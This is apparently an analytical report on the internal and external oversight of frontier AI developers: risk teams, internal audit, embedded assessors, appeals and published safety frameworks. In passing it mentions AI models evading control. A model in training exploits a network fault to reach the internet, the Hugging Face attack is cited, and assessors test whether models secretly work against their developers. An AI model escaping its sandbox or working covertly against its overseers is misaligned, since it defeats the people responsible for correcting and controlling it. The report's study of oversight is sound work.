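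At any company, if most of a team's incidents receive the highest rating that does not require telling the board, somebody should reread a sample of them, because some ratings may have been lowered to avoid a report.

### The London Whale

A company can also change the limit. JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office made the bets from London, and other traders called one of them the London Whale because the positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the affair in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

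The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, nearly three times a day. The bank's systems recorded the breaches and staff reported them, so the problem was not a lack of information.

In January, the trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. Senior management temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. Within days the office began to use a new formula, developed by one of its own analysts, that cut the office's measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. The traders could then take on more risk without breaching the limit. The bank later found errors in how staff had implemented the formula and withdrew it in May.

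Another measure suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's own risk officer dismissed the figures as "garbage", but they turned out to be nearly right.

The risk staff worked inside the division they watched, and the bank relied on that division's expertise to measure the division's risk. Either could have led to capture, but capture isn't the only explanation. The office had been working on the new formula for months before the breach, and a risk officer may sincerely distrust a number far higher than the last one. The bank's most senior executives also approved the temporary increase, so a more independent risk officer could still have lost the argument.

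An AI developer could easily repeat this. Suppose the coding agents' monitor is allowed to miss at most 20% of planted attacks, and it misses 30%. The team says that some of the attacks were unrealistic and removes them from the test, and the miss rate falls to 18%. The team may well be right about those attacks. The safest rule is that nobody may change a limit or a test while a product is in breach of it, unless someone outside the team approves the change and the old test continues alongside the new one for, say, three months. The board committee would then see both figures. This uses some computing time, and a bad test will occasionally delay a launch.

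### Remedies and what they cost

The charter can already give the board control over the pay and dismissal of the oversight body's head. The table lists this alongside the other main remedies.

| Remedy | Route it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The board controls the head's pay | Pay and promotion | Directors see little of her work and may simply ask the chief executive's opinion |
| Fixed terms | Reorganisation, if the term protects her post and staff | The company may be stuck with a poor head, and a good one may have to leave |
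| Cooling-off periods before an overseer joins a team she reviewed | Careers | Recruiting is harder, and the teams lose people who understand failures |
| Random assignment of reviewers | Favours and friendships with a particular team | Reviewers need time to learn unfamiliar products |
| Random rechecks | Any route that makes a reviewer's results differ from a second reviewer's | Skilled staff repeat work |
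| Pay not tied to launches or share price | Equity | Salaries have to rise, and some candidates will go elsewhere |

A fixed term protects the head most at the start. In her last year she needs another job, and the product teams may offer her one, so the company should also require a cooling-off period before she can join them. Replacing overseers regularly can also weaken oversight. University of Illinois (2015) describes research on outside auditors in which the benefit of a sceptical attitude "disappears and even reverses when auditors rotate". Thomson Reuters adds that rotation improved audits when the auditors started out believing that the client was honest. For the example developer, a single term of five or six years seems better than replacing people every two years.

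A fixed term doesn't protect the body from a reorganisation that leaves the head in place but takes away her staff. Any change to the body's staffing or reporting line should therefore need the committee's approval, and every open finding should have a named owner before the change takes effect.

Cooling-off periods should be narrow. If an auditor has reviewed all six teams, barring her from joining any of them is close to barring her from working for the company, while a two-year ban on joining the two teams she reviewed most leaves her four others. The company can also let junior auditors move on while the chief audit executive stays, which fits the evidence from Christ and colleagues that constant leadership limits the harm. If the chief comes from a product team and may go back, FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* lists safeguards from the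 Institute of Internal Auditors: the audit committee should help choose and evaluate her and look closely at how she covers her old area, and she should report to someone outside that area if possible.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were dozens of audit firms. The example developer has four auditors, and perhaps only two of them can examine the coding agents. It can pick one of those two at random, which is better than letting the team ask for its favourite. Choosing at random which launches get a deep review is easier and stops a team from preparing only for the launches it expects someone to examine.

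Rechecks take time that the auditors have already committed to other work. Their plan allots 430 days to audits of teams and release decisions. If half of that time goes on testing, repeating a fifth of the tests would take 43 days, nearly half of the reserve for incidents. The chief audit executive could begin by repeating one test in ten and increase the share if the results disagree. The second tester should not see the first one's answer, or she will tend to agree with it.

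If overseers do hold shares, the developer could have them sell on dates fixed when they join. They then couldn't time a sale around a launch, though they would still gain from a high price on those dates. Making them hold shares for several years gives them a reason to fear accidents, but only those that cost the company money.

None of these remedies does much to correct beliefs the reviewers share. Two reviewers who both trust the team will miss the same problem, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The body can hire some people from fields such as aviation or banking supervision, who may know less about AI but have no particular attachment to the company's mission. It can also assign some rechecks to an external assessor. If outsiders regularly find problems where the company's own reviewers found none, the directors will have evidence of a bias that the reviewers can't see.

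## Making the body answer for its own work

The remedies against capture protect the oversight body from the teams it watches, but they can also leave it accountable to nobody. A head who has a fixed term and her own budget, and who reports directly to the board, could be wrong for years before anyone has the authority to challenge her. At the example developer, the danger is greatest in the central risk team, which can hold a launch. Internal audit can also make mistakes that nobody notices.

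### How a well-protected body goes wrong

Suppose the coding agents team submits a new version, and the risk team holds it for being "not sufficiently robust". The engineers ask what would be sufficient. The risk team replies that revealing its threshold would help people get around it, so the engineers guess, rebuild the filter and wait. They suspect that the reviewer misread a chart, but only that reviewer can reconsider the decision.

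The risk team investigates a leak by reading engineers' chat messages, and keeps the access after it closes the case. Its software for finding malware in customers' sessions could just as easily list the customers who criticise the company. When a chatbot's answer about an election makes the news, the team adds political balance to its release checks, although its charter covers only serious harm. Each addition is easy to defend, and nobody has much reason to remove one. A one-day check takes up 200 days a year across 200 launches, even if it never finds anything.

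The board committee could stop this, but its members are part-time and none has built a monitor. They hear one expert account and approve it. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the directors have the right to decide, but the oversight body makes the decision because it is better informed.

The charter can limit surveillance and growth with fairly simple rules. The risk team should need an open case, approval from a named person outside the team, and an end date before it reads staff messages or customers' conversations. Internal audit can compare the access log with the list of cases. Release checks should lapse after two years unless the committee renews them. The committee should consider both what a check has caught and what harm it could prevent, because a check for a very rare disaster may be worth keeping even if it has caught nothing.

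### Published criteria and written reasons

Teams can aim for a standard only if they know what it is. The risk that they will build to the test is a good reason to hide the test items, but not the standard. For example, the risk team can announce that a monitor must catch 80% of planted attacks, while keeping the attacks secret and replacing them regularly.

For each hold, veto or approval of a new model, the body should write down which criterion it applied, what evidence it used, what it was unsure about and who decided. One page is usually enough. If the March decision had come with such a page, the engineers could have pointed to the misread chart the same day. Written reasons also help later reviewers treat similar cases the same way.

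The public doesn't know when or why OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it twice formally requested that a model be delayed and met no pushback. At other times, its requests for more data delayed a release. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked for little. A developer could publish the oversight body's reasons six months after each decision, leaving out whatever would help an attacker.

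### Appeals with a deadline

A team should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. A ten-day appeal is useless against a three-day hold, and each day of a hold costs about $2.9 million by the example developer's figures.

| Decision | Who hears the appeal | Deadline | If nobody rules in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-day hold | A senior member of the risk team who took no part in it | 1 working day | The hold ends on its original date |
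| A veto on a new model or a weaker safeguard | The board committee | 5 working days | The veto stands, and the full board takes the case |
| Refusal of an exception to a common standard | The chief risk officer | 10 working days | The refusal stands, and the committee hears of the delay |

Internal audit should not hear appeals, because it may later have to assess the outcome.

Appeals bias the body towards leniency. Suppose the risk team reviews 200 launches in a year, holds 20 and approves 180. The deployment teams appeal eight of the holds and win four. Nobody appeals an approval, because the people whom a faulty product might hurt don't know about the review, so the body is only corrected for being too strict. The developer can partly offset this by letting any employee, such as an embedded safety engineer, appeal an approval on the same terms.

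### Scoring both kinds of error

The body can err by approving a launch that has a serious fault or by holding one that is safe. It should record both kinds of error, but internal audit should decide what counts as an error, because the body would tend to judge itself leniently.

Suppose eight of the year's 20 holds uncovered a serious fault, while three of the 180 approved launches led to serious incidents. The body seems to have caught eight faults out of 11, or 73%. As with the coding agents' monitor, this counts only the faults that somebody noticed, so outside reviewers examine 30 of the other 177 approved launches in depth and find serious faults in two. At that rate, about 12 of the 177 are faulty, so the body caught eight out of 23, or 35%. Because the sample is so small, there could be anywhere from 2 to 36 hidden faults, and the body's share could be anywhere from 17% to 62%.

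Even this wide range assumes that the outside reviewers recognise every fault they look at. Comparing two independent lists can give an estimate of how many faults everyone missed. Suppose the body and an outside team separately examine the same launches. The body finds eight faults, the outsiders find ten, and four appear on both lists. The outsiders found half of the faults the body found, so they probably found about half of all faults, which implies a total of 20. The two lists contain 14 different faults between them, so both teams missed about six.

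The method fails if both teams look in the same places. If the outsiders had found all eight of the faults that the body found, the estimate would be ten faults in total, with none missed. That result could mean that the teams had found every fault or that both had missed the same ones.

Needless holds are hard to count for a different reason. The deployment team usually changes a product during a hold, so nobody sees what the original would have done. The team will say the fault was harmless, and the body will say the hold prevented a disaster. The fairest test is to have a reviewer who doesn't know what the body decided judge whether the original product breached the published standard.

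Both errors also have to count toward a single score. The table uses the earlier figures of $8.6 million for a three-day hold and $50 million for the expected harm from a missed fault (a 1% chance of $5 billion). It assumes that 23 launches in the year are faulty and that three days are enough to repair a fault.

| How the body behaves | Launches held | Faults caught | Faults missed | Cost of holds | Expected harm | Total |
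|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds nothing | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 | $1,150m | $1,150m |
| As now | 20 | 8 | 15 | $172m | $750m | $922m |
| Is stricter | 50 | 15 | 8 | $430m | $400m | $830m |
| Holds everything | 200 | 23 | 0 | $1,720m | 0 | $1,720m |

The committee needs to count both missed faults and needless holds, because the head of the body would do best on the first count by holding everything and on the second by holding nothing. The stricter body in the third row comes out ahead although 35 of its 50 holds are needless, and a committee that looked only at complaints about it would probably make it less strict. Its advantage disappears if a missed fault costs less than about $37 million on average, and nobody knows the average cost well. Directors who can't judge a monitor themselves can still use the table by asking which of its numbers the body and the teams disagree about.

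### Outside review of internal audit

Internal audit checks the risk team, but its own work also needs checking by someone else. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require an external quality assessment by a qualified, independent assessor at least once every five years. The auditors may instead assess themselves and have an independent outsider validate the result. The board should get the full results directly from the assessor.

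Five years between reviews is too long for a frontier developer. With major models released about 110 days apart, some 16 would come out in that time. A review every two years would suit the example developer better, with an extra one after any serious incident in an area that the auditors had recently passed.

Such a review mainly tests whether the auditors follow the standards, for example by staying independent and documenting their evidence. An audit function could pass while auditing the wrong things. The reviewers should therefore repeat two or three audits from the raw evidence and ask about risks the plan left out, such as those in the contracts team.

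The directors also need someone who can tell them whether a technical answer makes sense. A part-time adviser could read the body's reports before each meeting and suggest questions. The committee should choose her and pay her from its own budget, since an adviser from the oversight body would be judging her own colleagues' work.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

External assessors can inform the public as well as the board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo Research does external testing and would gain from more of it, but the Hugging Face attack, which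 began in an internal test, supports the paper's argument.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let assessors work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to outside assessment. Anthropic described its first arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

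| Developer and assessor | What the assessor examines | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; approved staff | Two reports, minus confidential details |
| OpenAI and METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, minus confidential details |
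| OpenAI and Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | A report on released models only |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", otherwise undefined | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Anthropic and METR | The risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six people, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions |
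| Anthropic and Accenture | Model evaluations, simulated attacks and unintended behaviour | More limited than METR's so far | More limited than METR's so far |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside assessors at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. METR is in the top tier, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

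OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Those models usually have the fewest safeguards, so some of the most important findings will go unpublished. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce may take disputes directly to it.

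Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, as Boise State Public Radio reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Engineers are unlikely to volunteer bad news under these conditions.

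Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors and is glad the work is happening at all, though he agrees it falls short of Altman's pledge.

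Companies have some good reasons to restrict publication, since a report might reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable if it has a limit, but without one, the weaknesses that take longest to fix would stay secret longest. The right to describe what a company withheld is perhaps the most valuable term in these agreements, because it helps readers judge how far to trust what was published.

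### Who pays the assessors

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and office space. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Working unpaid protects an assessor's independence, but someone else must then fund its staff, and donors may not want to pay indefinitely to inspect rich companies.

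Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the assessment, which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

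Accenture is far too large to depend on one client, but the managers who run the joint business depend on it more, and they would hear the complaints after a harsh report. The letter's rule would exclude many large consultancies, which are among the few firms able to supply dozens of assessors quickly. A developer that still wants to use one could pay it through a fund that an outsider controls, as in the Gujarat trial, and have an assessor without commercial ties repeat some of the work.

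Goodfire's independence is a separate problem. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. But it is hard to criticise a possible buyer, and a firm that helps debug a training run can't later give independent assurance about the same run.

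### AI Assurance Levels

Readers learn very little from the phrase "independently assessed" because the terms vary so much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. They range from AAL-1, which involves an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, which requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper calls for every frontier developer to reach at least AAL-1 and for the most advanced to aim for AAL-2 soon.

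At the example developer, an auditor might spend six weeks reading records that the central risk team has selected. She can judge whether those records support the company's claims, but she has to trust the team's selection. To guard against deception, she would need evidence that the company can't alter, such as a continuously updated copy of the logs stored elsewhere, so that she could detect deletions. Brundage and colleagues say that the highest levels still need technical work before anyone can apply them.

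The proposed audits would cover internal use of models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, so they would include the oversight body. An auditor could ask why the body held one launch and approved another.

A level measures how closely the auditors looked, and a thorough audit may still conclude that the company is unsafe. A developer that advertised its level without the findings would mislead people. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could turn into box-ticking, and that quality could fall as the supply of auditors grows, which it has to do fast. Fast growth and quality conflict, at least for a few years.

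### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees who are willing to explain things. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

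All three call the company's reasons pretexts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replies that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing any secrets. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had needed access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

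OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach went beyond what the researchers' public letter describes and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also told reporters that each had broken the rules more than once. It agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers. Balesni had feared that the company would cut off METR. The November agreement shows that it did not, though METR got less than it had asked for.

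The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep personnel files private, and working on safety should not protect someone who leaks secrets. But the remaining staff know only that three colleagues who spoke up or dealt with outsiders lost their jobs, and some may now say less.

The example developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by having an outside employment lawyer review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern or served as an assessor's contact in the past year. The lawyer would read the evidence in confidence and report to the board committee within five working days. The company could suspend the person's access in the meantime. The employee would get written reasons, and colleagues would at least know that someone independent had read the evidence.

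### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board in 2019 as an outside body to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an AI company's overseers need the power to make binding decisions, funding the company can't withdraw, and published reasons. They also want fixed terms for members and a public reply from the company, even to advice it is free to reject.

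Meta's Oversight Board reports more than 200 decisions about whether a post stays up, each binding on Meta. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the Board's own count Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part. That percentage has the weakness of any self-assessment, and it counts a small concession the same as full acceptance.

Critics have mostly attacked the Board's narrow reach. It has decided about three cases a month since its first rulings in January 2021, while users sent it more than a million appeals in 2022. Its decisions are binding on individual posts, but it can only advise on general policy, so it could not stop Meta from ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. Three months later, the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its regular procedure. An AI developer could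 similarly let its oversight body veto minor launches while executives alone decide on the next model.

The funding is more secure than most overseers' but not permanent. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back, but it can decline to provide more.

The Board's record supports published reasons best, because outsiders can cite its rulings to Meta and notice when the company ignores them. Binding decisions are harder to carry over to an AI developer because a mistaken approval matters far more. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. Binding power also suits the central risk team better than auditors and assessors, who would lose their independence if they had it. For auditors and assessors, the most useful of the two members' proposals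 is the duty to reply. The example developer could require management to answer every audit recommendation within 30 days, with reasons for any refusal, and publish those answers where it safely can.

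## Judging the arrangements developers have now

Outsiders can seldom watch a developer's overseers at work, so they have to judge them mainly from what the company publishes. The table covers six questions about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. "No" means the company has ruled the arrangement out in writing. "Not disclosed" means the company's safety framework does not mention the arrangement, though the company may still have it. A safety framework is the public document in which a company sets out how it manages severe risks.

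The answers for OpenAI come from its own documents, and those for Anthropic come from its 2025 policy and later changes. The answers for the other four companies come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so newer versions may differ. "Not assessed" marks points the study doesn't answer.

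| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one body cover every deployment team? | Only at board level | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Does oversight cover internal use? | Partly | Not in its legal framework, a critic says | Not assessed | Partly | Not assessed | Not assessed |
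| Who appoints the body's head? | The chief executive or a delegate | Not assessed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not assessed | Not disclosed |
| Can the body stop a release? | No, it only advises | Yes, on paper | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Does a separate function audit it? | Not disclosed | Outsiders check procedures; internal audit not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Partly | Not disclosed |
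| What does the company publish? | Test results and reasons for major releases | Risk reports, partly redacted, and dated safety goals | The capabilities it tracks | The risks it covers and model documentation | Test results and risk ratings | The risks it covers; it also promises test results |

The first row matters most for a company that wants a single oversight body. Stelling and colleagues gave all six companies 0% for a central function that coordinates AI risk management. OpenAI's board has a committee with a company-wide remit, but its members are part-time directors. It is more like the committee an oversight body would report to than the oversight body itself.

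### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have developed their practices over decades. A score of 0% means a framework contains nothing on a criterion, 25% means limited information, and 100% means the highest possible standard. One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others checked them for consistency between companies.

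| Developer | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 20% |

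The study also scored developers' advisory committees, giving OpenAI 90%, Meta 25% and Anthropic 10%. OpenAI scored high because it has a standing committee with clear duties, though the committee has little power. OpenAI got only 50% on a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, partly because its leaders can make decisions without the committee.

Microsoft did best on internal audit because its framework falls under the company's ordinary governance, which includes independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors test AI risks and safeguards or only check that staff followed the procedure.

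Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". A company of Google's size almost certainly has internal auditors, so its 10% probably reflects how little the framework covers. But outsiders can't tell whether those auditors ever examine its AI models.

The study's main limit is that it grades documents, so its scores don't reflect how careful a company's staff are or whether the company follows its framework. xAI, for example, committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. The study also doesn't measure quality, so a company can earn credit for promising an audit even if it picks an unqualified auditor. SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores,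 so readers can check the scores.

Some of the scores are already out of date. In 2025 none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference, but Anthropic has since agreed that it can't veto METR's findings. Frameworks can also get weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them. xAI gave no clear reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or wanted more freedom.

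A company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, compared with the median of 20%. The gap is much narrower for analysing risks, where the best provisions combined would score only 39%. Developers may have to invent better ways to measure AI risk, but they can adopt the risk officer, board committee and internal audit function that other industries already use.

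### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic relies more on one person than on a committee. Under its 2025 policy, the company committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and makes sure that the safety policy has enough resources. Before such a decision, staff write two reports for the officer and the chief executive, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards.

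Staff can also report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer's own conduct go to the directors. But an employee who thinks a safeguard is failing may not know whether the officer's approval is part of the problem.

Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer belongs to the first or the second line. Because the officer has the power to approve releases, the post is stronger than an adviser's and cannot belong to the third line. At the example developer, the closest equivalent would be a chief risk officer whose consent the teams need.

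The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect some of Anthropic's directors, is a further check from outside the board. Under the 2025 policy, the company consulted the trust on policy changes and shared its deployment decisions with the trust, along with the supporting reports and feedback, before going ahead. The policy did not give the trust a veto over releases.

Anthropic added to the trust's powers in version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026. The trust can now ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and gets regular briefings. This is better than letting the company choose its reviewers alone, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. However, Anthropic still proposes the reviewers. If it proposes only lenient ones, the trust can reject them all but can't appoint a stricter one.

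Version 3, which Anthropic released in February 2026, removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, though Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length in public. The change may affect the officer more than the description of the post suggests. Without a written rule that requires a pause, she must persuade the chief executive each time, usually while a competitor is about to release something.

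Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the new version's governance commitments as similar to the previous version's, so the officer's post probably still exists. Version 3.1 (2026) has separate sections on Risk Reports, external review and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for the company's safety work.

The roadmap gives outsiders something definite to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal to build an automated system for finding ways past the filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

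Anthropic also wrote the test and judged the result. The example developer's auditors would rate the goal "done, not confirmed". An outside reviewer could settle the matter fairly quickly by comparing the two lists of flaws.

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of decisions that included delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these decisions involved substantial sacrifice, but they aren't evidence that the compliance framework covers internal use.

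OpenAI likewise has a voluntary policy and a separate document written for regulators. A state can most easily enforce the document that a developer publishes to meet a legal duty. If that document covers less than the voluntary policy, some of the company's most important promises may be the hardest to enforce.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's main overseer below the board is the Safety Advisory Group. It reviews a report on a model's dangerous capabilities before any launch within its remit. If the model may have reached a dangerous level, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

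Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair. The same person makes the final decision on each launch and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI adds that its leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision.

The group covers any launch significant enough that the existing reports no longer apply, whichever team is behind it. For example, the coding agents team could remove its permission prompt without involving the group only if the existing reports still applied. In unclear cases the group decides, so a team can't exempt its own product, but someone still has to tell the group about the change.

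The group also considers only three areas of risk under the framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Someone else is probably responsible for the risk that the coding agent accidentally deletes a customer's files. The narrow remit gives the group time to study the gravest risks properly, but it also means the group does not oversee everything the six teams do.

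Members serve for one year and need the leadership's approval to stay on. A chair who opposes a launch could therefore lose the post at the next appointment without being dismissed. This is weaker protection than banks give their chief risk officers.

OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore have trouble keeping it secret from staff. The public has no right to ask for this summary, and although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, it does not promise to publish the group's advice.

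The framework covers agents used only by OpenAI's staff if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Models at the highest level of danger, which OpenAI calls Critical, also need safeguards during development. These rules did not prevent the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

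OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August it has also monitored every use of its newer Astra model that involves tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required, so a training run with $100 million of computing would cost about $20 million more. This expense gives teams a strong reason to ask for exemptions. A rule based on the model's capability is harder to avoid than one that lets each team estimate its own risk.

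OpenAI has also centralised its controls for stopping research models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's controls from research to release, including a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so individual projects don't need their own off switches.

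A faster switch helps only once somebody has decided to use it, and in July staff took hours to begin stopping the tests. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a network fault and gained limited access to the internet. The halt shows that management will interrupt expensive work, but not that the Safety Advisory Group could have forced it to.

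### The Frontier Governance Framework and the board committee

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which meets California's requirement for a public framework and summarises the one that OpenAI needs under the European code of practice. It covers models that OpenAI has released, and extends the same process to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around the company's oversight. The framework treats misuse by OpenAI's own staff as a security matter, with measures such as staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity.

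The legal department runs the process for updating this framework, and legal and compliance reviews check that the risk management functions follow it. These reviews are useful, but they test whether people obey the rules more than whether the rules work. OpenAI names no internal audit function in the public document. That document is only a summary, and the version for the European authorities may name one, so the answer in the table is "not disclosed" rather than "no".

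Two groups of directors share the oversight. The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for European purposes. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. Both groups see material changes to the framework. One group may notice something the other missed, but each may also assume that the other has asked the hard questions.

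OpenAI also has two incident plans, one for AI safety and one for cybersecurity. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company would seem to fall under both, which makes a shared incident register even more useful.

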